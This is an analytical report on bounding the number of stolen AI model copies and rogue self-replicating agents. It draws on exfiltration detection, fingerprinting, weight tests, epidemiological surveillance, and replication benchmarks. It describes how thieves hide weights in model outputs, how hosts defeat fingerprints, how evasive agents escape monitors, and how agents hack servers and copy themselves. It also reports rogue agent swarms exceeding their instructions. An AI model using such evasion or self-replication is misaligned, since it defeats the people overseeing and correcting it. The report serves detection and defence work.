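RAND judged in 2024 that developers could not yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, meaning well-funded state operations. Logs that show no sign of theft are therefore better evidence against theft by ordinary criminals than against theft by a government.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the 2024 work to the know-how behind models. They point out that a developer can gather its weights on secured servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The experts they consulted considered theft through people highly feasible for attackers at every level. A rival that used stolen know-how to train its own model would have no copy of the original weights, so a count of unsanctioned copies should exclude that model.

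### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A compromised server could also leak weights a little at a time by hiding them in its answers to users, so the total volume of traffic would look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model, running correctly, would have produced the answers the server sent.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, develop a version of this check that can run indefinitely. A trusted server receives the same prompts, and the system compares the two sets of answers. Small numerical variations can change a model's choice of word even on an uncompromised server, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of theft. A patient thief could also keep each answer within the normal range of variation. The method therefore combines evidence from many answers.

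In a simple version of such a method, a score starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by

(probability of this result if weights are leaking) / (probability of this result if they aren't).

If nothing is leaking, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. Suppose 10% of answers fail to match when a server is not leaking, and 20% when it is. Each mismatch doubles the score, and each match multiplies it by about 0.89. A leaking server's score would reach 100 after roughly 100 answers on average.

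Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues state that their guarantee requires the normal mismatch rate they measure on trusted traffic to also hold for the traffic they monitor. If honest servers actually failed to match on 15% of answers, the system would raise a false alarm after about 1,200 answers on average. They tested the method on four models, against one simulated thief who knew how the replay worked and one who didn't. A thief can make detection harder by hiding less data in each answer, but the theft then takes longer.

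That trade-off can limit how many copies get out. If monitoring would almost certainly catch any leak faster than ten megabytes a day, leaking a terabyte unnoticed by this route would take about 270 years.

### Known leaks

As of early December 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its weights this year. This is weak evidence that no theft occurred, because a developer may not detect a theft, and current reporting rules don't guarantee that the public will hear of one.

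Reports of other kinds of unauthorised use can sound like reports of stolen weights. In April, Fortune (2026) covered a report that a group had gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was offered to only about 40 organisations. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor. The group could apparently use the model, but that doesn't mean it had the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers the American agencies' warning about imitating models through distillation rather than copying their weights.

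One of the best-known leaks was of Meta's LLaMA model. In early 2023, Meta offered the model's weights to researchers it approved case by case. In March, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Fortune (2023) quoted a description of this as the first leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. According to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), the full model was online within days of its release to researchers.

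In January 2024, a model called Miqu spread on 4chan. VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. According to The Decoder, Mistral had trained that model on top of Meta's Llama 2. Because the customer already had the file, Mistral's own logs might have recorded only an authorised delivery.

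RAND cited news reports of these two leaks when it wrote that there was "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model escaping irreversibly. This count of leaks doesn't indicate how many copies exist.

### What download counts can show

Both models spread through public links, but the copies are still hard to count. LLaMA spread through torrents, a form of file-sharing in which people download pieces of a file from one another. A computer that has the whole file and offers it to others is called a seeder. The number of seeders at any moment is roughly a minimum for the number of complete copies that exist then, because it leaves out everyone who downloaded the file and then stopped sharing it. The minimum is only rough because IP addresses don't correspond exactly to machines.

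An analyst can use the formula that relates live population to footprint to estimate how many people shared the file in total. If a torrent had an average of 200 seeders over 60 days, and each stayed for two days, about 200 × 60 / 2 = 6,000 people seeded it. Some will have since deleted the file, and others may have copied it to a dozen machines, so the number of copies that exist now could be lower or higher than 6,000.

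CyberScoop reported that LLaMA was available through "a variety of torrents", so a count from one torrent would also have missed copies downloaded through the others. Adding the torrents' totals would count anyone who used two of them twice. Some copies never passed through a torrent. When a journalist asked the developer shawwn about downloading LLaMA from 4chan, shawwn replied that the files had come from Facebook itself.

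Counters on ordinary download pages can overstate the number of copies, because a program that fetches the same file every night adds 365 downloads a year without adding a second copy. None of these figures measure how many copies are running, and many people who download a large model never run it.

### Recognising a model from its answers

A model fingerprint is a pattern in a model's answers or weights that identifies it. *IrisFP* (2026) describes the usual procedure for fingerprinting a model by its answers. The developer prepares a secret set of questions and records how its own model answers them. The developer then sends the same questions to a suspect service, counts the matching answers, and declares the suspect model a copy if the count passes a threshold.

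The threshold determines which errors the test makes. Suppose the test has 20 questions, and an unrelated model has a 10% chance of giving the expected answer to each, an unaltered copy has an 80% chance, and a heavily altered copy has a 40% chance.

| Matches required | Unrelated models flagged | Unaltered copies found | Altered copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3% | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 8 | 0.04% | over 99.9% | 58% |
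| 11 | under 0.0001% | 99.7% | 13% |

A strict threshold almost eliminates false matches but misses most of the altered copies. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. Models trained on similar text may give the same unusual answer to several questions, which would produce more false matches than the table shows.

Asking a model for its name is not a reliable way to identify it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, found that most models can't correctly state their own version and that many name the wrong one. For instance, openchat_3.5 gave its name as ChatGPT, probably because it was trained on ChatGPT's output.

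The researchers' own method sends a model eight prompts, such as a question about who created it or a request that a cautious model will refuse. A small program learns to recognise each model from its answers. Operators can change a model's instructions and how random its answers are, so the researchers trained the program on 75 setups per model and tested it on instructions and settings that weren't used in training.

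The program picked the right model from 42 candidates 95% of the time with all eight questions, and 90% of the time with three. Random guessing would have been right about 2% of the time. Another version, which lets users add models without retraining, was right 91% of the time, or 81% on models left out of its training. A developer looking for copies of a new model would need this version.

LLMmap was least accurate on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mostly because it confused the model with close relatives, such as a version that another company had fine-tuned (trained further on new data). This confusion might help someone searching for stolen weights, who would want to find fine-tuned copies too.

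LLMmap doesn't reliably connect altered copies to the original. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested it on 22 models derived from others. LLMmap ranked the correct parent first for only five of them and in the top three for 11. It rated a true parent and descendant as more alike than a false pair about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper proposes a rival method, so its authors had an interest in LLMmap doing poorly. The original LLMmap study never claimed to trace descent.

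A test designed for this purpose did better. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 600 models from Hugging Face and compares the distribution of a suspect model's answers with that of a possible parent. The test found 80–90% of the true relationships, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real. The 90–95% figure depends on how many of the tested pairs were related, so it would be much lower in a search where hardly any were. The largest of these models had four billion weights, far fewer than a leading model is likely to have.

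### Testing for an exact match

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask a narrower question, which is whether a service is running exactly the model it advertises. They send 25 prompts to the service and to a trusted copy, collecting ten answers to each. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token, a word or part of a word. The distance between the services is then

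(average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

If both services run the same model, answers from different services should be as similar as answers from the same service, and the distance will be close to zero. To decide whether a distance is too large to be due to chance, the researchers compare it with the distances between two sets of answers from the trusted copy.

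When set to wrongly flag 5% of exact copies as different, the test typically detected 77.4% of compressed or watermarked models. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time. It detected every swap to a completely different model, except swaps between members of the Llama family, which it detected about three times in four.

This sensitivity is a drawback for someone looking for stolen weights. The test would accept about 95% of exact copies but reject most compressed ones, although both contain the stolen model. When Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial services offering Llama models, 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some gave answers further from the original model's than a different model's would have been. If those services were running the advertised weights, their software and settings caused the difference.

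*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied both methods to unofficial resellers of well-known models, and the results broadly agreed. For example, both indicated that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from OpenAI's. According to the paper, passing the equality test doesn't certify a service as genuine, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

A match at a reseller would need another check, because the reseller may have no weights and just pass each question on to the developer. The developer could send the suspect service a question containing a unique phrase, then search for that phrase in its own logs and those of any cloud companies that host the model with permission. If the phrase appeared, the developer would have found an account reselling access rather than a stolen copy.

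### Planted fingerprints

A developer can also train its model to give a particular answer to a secret prompt. An unrelated model is very unlikely to give the same answer by accident. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) introduces a method for doing this and reports that the fingerprint survived extensive fine-tuning and did not make the model worse.

Whoever holds a copy may alter it simply to make it cheaper to run or better at some task. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the standard tests of whether a fingerprint survives such changes. They include fine-tuning, quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision), pruning (removing some weights), and merging (combining the weights with another model's). *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), for example, uses two levels of quantisation, two of pruning, and fine-tuning on four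 datasets.

Planted fingerprints generally pass the milder tests. In *FPEdit* (2025), the fingerprint worked almost perfectly after quantisation, and ordinary questions never triggered it. It became less reliable as the researchers merged in more of a clean model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also found that fingerprints survived quantisation, and that most models kept them after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations.

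These results are less reassuring if the person holding the copy wants to hide it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) concludes that a hostile host could defeat ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful. Natural fingerprints can also fail. In the LLMmap study, the method's accuracy fell by more than half when a service interfered with some of its own answers, although the researchers recovered most of it by changing their questions. The share of fingerprints that survive ordinary fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to the share of deliberately disguised copies a search would find.

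The developer also has to plant the fingerprint before the theft. If the developer gave each authorised recipient a version with a different fingerprint, a match would show whose copy had leaked, and finding two different fingerprints would mean at least two leaks. The thief's duplicates would all have the same fingerprint, so the developer could not use it to count them.

### Comparing the weights themselves

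If investigators have the suspect file, they can compare its weights directly with the original's. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use the fact that training starts from random numbers. A model contains thousands of small processing units whose order is arbitrary. If two models started from different random numbers, unit 17 of one is no more likely to resemble unit 17 of the other than to resemble any other unit. In a fine-tuned copy, unit 17 usually still resembles the original's unit 17 more than it resembles the original's other units.

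The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using every unit once. It then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. For unrelated models, every order is equally likely, so the researchers can calculate an exact p-value, the probability that chance would produce a result at least as strong.

The test covered all 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, and it gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of the original model's training. The test also confirmed that the leaked Miqu model was derived from Llama 2.

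Someone could defeat this version by rearranging the file without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another test, which first realigns the two models and can also compare models with different architectures. It lacks the mathematical guarantee, but it gave values close to zero for every related pair they tried, including some in which they had retrained whole layers. Its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked like chance, as they should.

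Comparing weights also distinguishes copies from imitations, which are models trained only on another model's answers. An imitation starts from its own random weights, so this test classifies it as unrelated to the original, while a test that compares answers could easily misclassify it as a copy.

### Searching 100,000 services

Suppose a developer finds 100,000 public services that run language models, perhaps through internet scans, and asks each one its secret questions. Suppose also that 20 of the services run stolen copies, and that the fingerprint detects 80% of copies and wrongly matches 1% of other models. The search would produce 16 true matches and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one match in 60 would be real.

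Subtracting the expected false matches won't give the number of copies. Even if the developer knew the false-match rate was exactly 1%, chance alone would make the number of false matches vary between about 940 and 1,060. That variation is far larger than the 16 real matches.

A second fingerprint with the same error rates but unrelated errors would leave about 13 real matches and 10 false ones. But a model trained on the original's answers might well match both fingerprints, and so might a related model that the developer had released openly.

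To expect fewer than one false match across 100,000 services, the developer would need a false-match rate below one in 100,000. Published tests are far too small to establish this. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), the largest set of unrelated models for Llama-3-8B has 579 members. A method with a false-match rate of 0.5% would have about a 5% chance of making no errors on all 579, but would produce about 500 false matches in 100,000 services. The paper's counts also show that the 579 models are all fine-tuned or compressed descendants of only four other models, so models from other families could behave quite differently.

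Comparing weights would almost eliminate false matches. If investigators had 100,000 files and accepted only p-values below one in a billion, they would expect about 0.0001 false matches. But the operator of a suspect service won't usually hand over its weights, and a court or the police would probably want some evidence before demanding them. Investigators might therefore use a service's answers to identify suspected copies, then compare weights to confirm them.

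Each search can also weaken the next one. To question 100,000 services, the developer has to show its secret prompts to 100,000 operators, any of whom may keep a record. The developer would be safer dividing the prompts into sets and saving one to check the matches.

### Copies that nobody can question

The copies most worth finding may not be on any public service. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that thieves would rarely profit from selling public access to a stolen model, because they couldn't match a large developer's prices. A state that wanted the model for its own hacking or research would have no reason to let strangers use it. Even a perfect fingerprinting test, run on every public service, would miss a copy kept private.

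Investigators can use a fingerprint to identify any copy of a model that they can query or inspect, but not to find copies that run on a private network or sit unused on a disk. A confirmed match also doesn't show how many copies the operator has, unless investigators seize the machines and compare each file with the original.

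## What a search that finds nothing can show

A developer that checks 1,000 servers and finds no stolen copy of its model may be able to show that copies are rare, but not that none exist. Veterinarians and epidemiologists face the same problem when a country wants to declare itself free of a disease, because they can't test every cow or every person. They choose a level of infection and calculate how likely their tests were to find at least one case if the disease had been that common. If that chance was high and they found no cases, they can rule out that level of infection, but not a lower one.

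### The rule of three

Suppose a share *p* of all servers run stolen copies, and the developer checks *n* servers picked at random with a test that never fails. The chance that it finds nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

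Real tests miss some cases. If a test detects a share *s* of the cases it is used on (its sensitivity), each check finds a copy with probability *p* × *s*. The limit then applies to *p* × *s*, so the limit on *p* is about 3 / (*n* × *s*). The table shows what a search of 1,000 servers, drawn at random from a million, can rule out if it finds nothing.

| Test sensitivity | Upper limit on share | Upper limit among a million servers |
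|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 10% | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 30% | 300,000 |
| Zero or unknown | None | None |

The last row matters most for hidden copies. If the test can't detect copies behind a login, the search is equally likely to find nothing whether there are no such copies or half a million.

Coverage matters as much as sensitivity. If the developer checks all million servers, the probability of missing all *D* copies is (1 − *s*)^*D*. At a sensitivity of 10%, that probability falls to about 5% when *D* is 28. If this weak test finds nothing, the developer can therefore put an upper limit of about 28 on the number of copies if it checked every server, but only 30,000 if it sampled one server in a thousand.

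Readers can easily mistake an upper limit for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95% limits to be cautious can backfire when those limits are used in further calculations. A regulator who planned for 30,000 stolen copies because a search had failed to exclude them would be making this mistake. Winkler and his co-authors prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what people already believed about the rate and updates it with the search result, but they note that starting assumptions meant to be neutral can give conflicting answers. After 1,000 checks that find nothing, one common assumption gives a 95% limit of 0.3% and another gives about 0.19%. Prior opinions about stolen models differ far more than these two assumptions do, so the starting belief could determine the result.

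### Design prevalence and scenario trees

No sample can rule out a single case, so a claim of freedom from disease needs a stated threshold. Epidemiologists call this the design prevalence, the level of infection the surveillance is designed to detect. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* takes its threshold for two cattle diseases, 0.2% of herds, from the international animal health code. With a perfect test, ruling out infection at that level would take about 1,500 randomly chosen herds. The threshold is a share of herds because infected cattle cluster, and finding one infected animal is enough to identify the herd. For agents that work in swarms, the equivalent would be the share of operators with at least one rogue agent.

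Most countries rely on vets' reports, slaughterhouse inspections and laboratory results, each covering different animals, rather than a single survey. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) introduced a way to combine such sources. For each source, the analyst draws a scenario tree, whose branches are the steps between an infection and its detection. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of detection by that path, and adding these chances together gives the chance that the source detects a given infected animal.

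Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, applied this method to polio in Australia, where doctors are supposed to report every child under 15 with sudden limp paralysis and send stool samples to a laboratory. At a design prevalence of one infection per 100,000 people, Australia would have had about 199 infections, about 40 of them in children under 15. The virus would have paralysed at most about 1% of those children. Doctors had sent adequate samples in only 29% of reported cases, and the laboratory test missed about 3% of infected samples.

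Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gave the system an 8.2% chance of detecting the virus in any one month. At one infection per million people, the chance was 0.9%. Meeting the World Health Organization's (WHO) targets, mainly by sampling 80% of cases, would have raised the 8.2% chance to 23.8%.

Clear months add up. If *P* is the probability of freedom before a month's results and *S* is that month's sensitivity, then after a month with no cases it becomes

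*P* / (*P* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *S*)).

Before adding the next month's results, the analyst lowers the probability of freedom slightly, because the virus may have arrived since. Watkins and colleagues started from 50%, and five years without a case raised it to 96.9% at the higher design prevalence but only to 56.5% at the lower one. This was strong evidence against 199 infections but almost no evidence against 20.

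Clear results can raise the probability of absence only up to a limit. Another 15 clear years would have raised the 96.9% only to 97.8%, because old results lose value as fast as new ones come in. The limit depends on how the chance of a new arrival compares with the monthly sensitivity, and it could be low for stolen weights. If each month there were a 2% chance that somebody stole a copy, and searches had a 10% chance of finding any that existed, the probability that no stolen copies existed could never rise above about 82%, however many months the searches found nothing.

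To combine sources, the analyst multiplies their chances of missing the disease:

combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − *S*1) × (1 − *S*2) × (1 − *S*3).

*Surveillance optimisation to detect poliovirus in the pre-eradication era* (O'Reilly, Grassly and colleagues, 2020) used this formula for England and Wales. Reports of paralysis and tests on patients with illnesses such as meningitis had a 9.6% chance of detecting wild poliovirus in a given month. Monthly sewage tests at four sites would have had a 19.2% chance, and combining them with the existing surveillance would have given a 27.0% chance. Sampling the same sites twice as often would have helped only moderately, because the extra samples would have covered the same people.

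The formula assumes that each source misses cases independently of the others, and Martin, Cameron and Greiner include corrections for when this isn't true. Three independent searches that each detect half of all rogue agents will together detect 87.5%. If all three miss the same half, they will together detect only 50%, and finding nothing puts no limit on the number of agents that the searches can't detect.

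### Polio and silent spread

Detecting polio by watching for paralysis is an extreme case of checking everybody with a weak test. About 70% of people infected with polio have no symptoms. The *Factsheet about poliomyelitis* from ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency, puts the rate of permanent paralysis at one in 200 infections for type 1 of the virus. The chance that 600 such infections would paralyse nobody is about 5%, so a country with no paralytic cases could still have had up to about 600 infections.

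Other types of poliovirus cause paralysis less often. *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?* uses a ratio of one case of paralysis per 1,900 infections for vaccine-derived type 2, a strain that develops when the weakened virus in oral vaccine spreads for a long time among unvaccinated people. At that ratio, if no paralysis is reported, there could still have been up to about 5,700 infections, or 11,400 if doctors miss half the cases. These limits cover only people who aren't immune to paralysis. Vaccinated people can still catch and pass on the virus, but they wouldn't appear in the paralysis figures, however many were infected.

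People infected with poliovirus shed it in their faeces whether or not they feel ill, so sewage tests can detect infections that paralysis reports miss. In July 2022, New York confirmed polio in one paralysed adult living in Rockland County. Ryerson, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Wastewater Testing and Detection of Poliovirus Type 2*, report finding type 2 poliovirus in 89 of 1,076 sewage samples from the region, some of which health departments had originally collected to monitor Covid. The earliest Rockland sample containing virus related to the patient's dated from 23 May, about two months before the diagnosis, and at least five counties showed signs of sustained spread. A model host that keeps its logs could similarly search old traffic again once it knows what a particular group of agents looks like.

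In late 2024, sewage tests in Europe detected type 2 poliovirus, although no human infections had been reported. *Detection of Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Type 2 in Wastewater* (Huseynov, Saxentoff and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 sites in five countries. All the European samples shared 13 mutations that their closest known African relatives lacked. Poliovirus gains about one mutation a month, so the virus had probably spread for about a year in places that the European network didn't sample. Stolen model weights don't mutate on their own, so investigators who recovered an unaltered copy couldn't date the theft by counting mutations.

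WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) lists 17 more type 2 detections in Germany in 2025 and three of wild type 1, again with no paralysis. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Detection of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 (WPV1) in Environmental Sample in Germany* (2025) links the wild virus, found in Hamburg, to a sewage sample taken in Afghanistan about six weeks earlier. One positive sample doesn't establish local spread, since a single traveller can account for it. Ryerson and colleagues caution that sewage tests don't show how many people are infected, and that a negative test doesn't guarantee that a community is free of the virus.

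A negative test is stronger evidence of absence at some sites than at others. *Population sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis and environmental surveillance* estimates that in Pakistan, paralysis reports had a 30.0% chance of detecting type 1 virus in a district and its neighbours in a given month. A single sewage sample had a 59.4% chance on average, ranging from 33.3% to 79.2% between sites. Four samples a month combined with paralysis reports had a 98.1% chance. Paralysis reports alone would therefore have had a 70% chance of missing the virus, compared with about 2% when combined with the four sewage samples. Kroiss, Ahmadzai and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the sensitivity of the polio environmental surveillance system*, argue that the sensitivity of individual sites is so uncertain that negative results are hard to interpret.

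### What a search for agents would need

Model weights could be stolen many times without any theft becoming public. If developers noticed half of all thefts and one in ten of those became public, 5% of thefts would come to light, and a year without a public case would be compatible with up to 58 thefts. Both assumed rates are invented, and nobody has good figures to replace them. The lack of public reports was misleading in the summer of 2026, when no outsider reported the agents' posts on the German wiki for more than three months.

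To set a better limit, investigators would first need a sampling frame, a list of everything the search is supposed to cover. A sample of one cloud company's customers can put an upper limit on the share of stolen copies only on that company's machines. There is no list of all the private machines that could run a leading model. A model host's logs are a complete frame for its own service. Honeypots have no frame, so a honeypot that catches nothing sets no limit by itself.

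Even with a perfect sampling frame, random sampling is a poor way to find something rare. If a host samples 3,000 of its ten million monthly agent runs, and reviewers who never make mistakes find no rogue ones, up to 10,000 of the month's runs could still be rogue. Lowering that limit to 100 would take 300,000 reviews. An automatic monitor that reads every run is much more powerful. If it independently detects each rogue run with a probability of 80%, and there are two, the chance that it misses both is 4%.

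That calculation needs the second requirement, a detection probability for each agent, and assumes that missing one agent doesn't make missing another more likely. Agents in a swarm share methods, so a monitor may miss all of them for the same reason. In the worst case, a monitor with 80% sensitivity has a 20% chance of missing all 1,200 agents in a swarm. Here too, the host should count a swarm as one case.

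The search's sensitivity depends on the reviewers who check the monitor's alerts as well as on the monitor. Watkins and colleagues could assume that the Australian system had no false positives, because follow-up tests can settle whether a child has polio. A host's reviewers must decide whether an operator authorised an action, and they will sometimes dismiss a real case. If the monitor flags 80% of rogue runs and reviewers recognise three quarters of those, the search's overall sensitivity is 60%.

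Last, the searches must be independent of each other. A host's monitor and a volunteer's web search may be independent for agents that use a hosted model, but both could miss an agent running on stolen weights.

### Planting test agents and marked files

Investigators can measure sensitivity by planting cases and counting how many the search finds. A host could have test agents imitate unauthorised behaviour against its own decoy systems, without telling the monitor's operators. If the monitor finds 16 of 20, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. A cautious analyst would use 56%.

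If the monitor finds all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3/20 by the rule of three, so the host can claim a sensitivity of at least about 85%. If it finds none, its sensitivity is probably below 15% and may be zero, so its earlier blank results are very weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

A developer could test its theft alarms with a marked file of random numbers, as large as its real weights and stored beside them. A test team would try to copy the file out, and the developer would record how many attempts its staff noticed. The result would apply only to the routes the team tried. If staff noticed 27 of 30 network transfers, the developer still wouldn't know how likely they were to notice someone carrying a disk out of the building.

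Planted copies could also make up for a missing sampling frame, because searchers wouldn't need to know how many servers exist. Suppose a developer adds a fingerprint to an openly released model, so that no valuable weights are at risk, and installs it on 50 servers of the kinds thieves might use. A separate team, which doesn't know where the copies are, then searches for them. If it finds ten, the 20% success rate accounts for both the copies on servers it never reached and the copies it reached but didn't recognise. If an equally thorough search for stolen copies then found none, the upper limit would be about 13 copies, or about 28 using the lower end of the interval for the success rate.

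The limit holds only for copies that are about as easy to find as the planted ones, and testers are likely to plant copies that are easier to find than the kinds thieves might use. Testers know what the search looks for, need permission to use the servers, and have to be able to stop a test agent at any time. Investigators can check a search method against real cases by running it on old data from a known incident and seeing how much of the incident it would have found. METR's automated search for falsified transcripts, for example, missed some known cases.

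### When the hidden members are hiding

A model thief can avoid the servers a developer is likely to check, and a sufficiently capable agent might do the same, whereas poliovirus doesn't avoid the sewage plants that scientists sample. Many people would conclude that a search that finds nothing is therefore uninformative, because it can't find the agents that matter most.

The mathematics supports part of this. Divide the population into ordinary copies, which make up a share *p*1 of servers and which the test detects with probability *s*1, and evasive copies, with a share *p*2 and probability *s*2. A blank search of *n* servers gives

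*p*1 × *s*1 + *p*2 × *s*2 ≤ 3 / *n*.

If *s*2 is zero, the second term disappears and *p*2 can take any value. Checking more servers lowers the limit on ordinary copies but still puts no limit on *p*2.

Searching can also make the problem worse over time. Suppose 100 agents would keep running until found, and each month a search has a 50% chance of finding each of 90 of them and a 1% chance of finding each of the other ten. After six months, about 11 agents would remain, more than nine of them from the harder-to-find ten. The average chance of finding an agent would have dropped from 45% a month to about 7%. If the search found nothing in the seventh month, an analyst who still used 45% would greatly overestimate how strongly that result suggested that few agents remained.

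But the same inequality still gives a firm limit on *p*1. With 1,000 clean checks and a sensitivity of 50% for ordinary copies, at most 0.6% of servers run an ordinary copy, however many evasive copies there are. O'Reilly and colleagues' work on polio shows that such a limit is useful but narrow. Using clinical surveillance, they put the probability that England and Wales were free of wild poliovirus above 99.9%. The same surveillance had only about a 1% chance each month of detecting vaccine-derived virus. Vaccine-derived type 2 was circulating in the UK two years later, which didn't contradict the estimate for wild virus.

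A limit of this kind is useful only if investigators define the class before they search, using features they can reproduce in a planted test. For example, they could define it as agents that use a hosted model through an ordinary account for at least a day. If they defined it as agents that don't hide well, they could afterwards exclude any agent the search missed, and the claim could never be wrong.

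An absence of clumsy agents is evidence against skilful ones only if the two tend to occur together. If at least one clumsy agent appeared for every skilful one, the limit on the number of clumsy agents would also be a limit on the number of skilful ones. This is fairly plausible for agents that go beyond their instructions during ordinary work, since the known swarms of 2026 left a great deal in public view. It is much less plausible for stolen weights, because a government with a private copy has no reason to leave a clumsier one on a public server.

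Sewage tests detect polio better than paralysis reports do because infected people shed the virus whether or not they have symptoms. A search for evasive agents would likewise have to measure something they can't avoid using, and the most obvious candidate is the processors that run their model.

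## Upper limits from replication tests, growth models and computing supply

The size of a population of self-copying agents is limited by its starting date and growth rate, and by the processors available to run its models. Researchers could use either limit to estimate the maximum number of hidden agents, even if every search had found nothing. The growth limit depends on how quickly agents can set up working copies of themselves, which several groups have now tested, and the hardware limit depends on how many suitable processors somebody could be using unnoticed.

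### Reproduction number, doubling time and capacity

Epidemiologists describe how a disease spreads by its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. For a self-copying agent, *R* is the number of working copies that each copy makes before somebody shuts it down. If a copy makes *b* new ones a day and lasts *D* days on average, then

*R* = *b* × *D*.

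A population grows if *R* is above one and dies out if it is below one. Its early growth rate is *r* = *b* − 1 / *D*, and its doubling time is ln 2 / *r*. An agent that makes a new copy every two days and lasts ten days has an *R* of five and a doubling time of about 1.7 days. If defenders shut copies down after two days on average, *R* falls to one and the population stops growing, even though the agents are just as capable.

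Doubling can't continue once most of the available machines are taken. The logistic model allows for this with a capacity, *K*, the largest population that the available machines can support:

growth per day = *r* × *N* × (1 − *N* / *K*).

While the number of copies, *N*, is small, the term in brackets is close to one and the population doubles steadily. Growth slows as *N* rises and stops when *N* reaches *K*.

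Code Red, which spread in July 2001, is a standard example. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, used a network telescope to count about 359,000 infected addresses in less than 14 hours. The number doubled about every 37 minutes at first. At that rate, one infected machine would become 359,000 in about 11 hours and more than 500 billion within a day, over 100 times the number of IPv4 addresses. But the worm could infect only computers with a particular flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and it soon ran out of them.

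The Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds but infected only about 75,000 machines. The growth rate is therefore a poor predictor of the final size, which depends mainly on the carrying capacity, *K*.

Before a population gets near its capacity, its estimated size depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. One copy becomes about a million in 60 days if the population doubles every three days, but only about 1,000 if it doubles every six. A growth model can therefore give a useful upper limit only if researchers know the fastest rate at which agents could spread and when they began spreading.

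### What replication tests have measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced RepliBench in 2025 to test the separate skills an agent would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computers and setting up a model on them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 50% chance in ten attempts would correspond to only about a 7% chance in each. RepliBench also never required a model to perform all the steps in sequence.

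Scores on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stresses that the improvement was only in "controlled, simplified environments". AISI thought models would probably fail in real conditions, partly because they had difficulty getting and keeping access to new computers.

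*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), a review, compares RepliBench with another 2025 test, in which a model copied itself to a machine it already had access to. It rates RepliBench as weak evidence that models can't replicate on their own and the other test as weak evidence that they can. Later tests partly fill the gap between the two by requiring agents to break into the machine first.

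Air and colleagues, working with Palisade Research, ran a replication test in which agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable web server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and start the model there.

| Agent's model | Weights it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
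| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |

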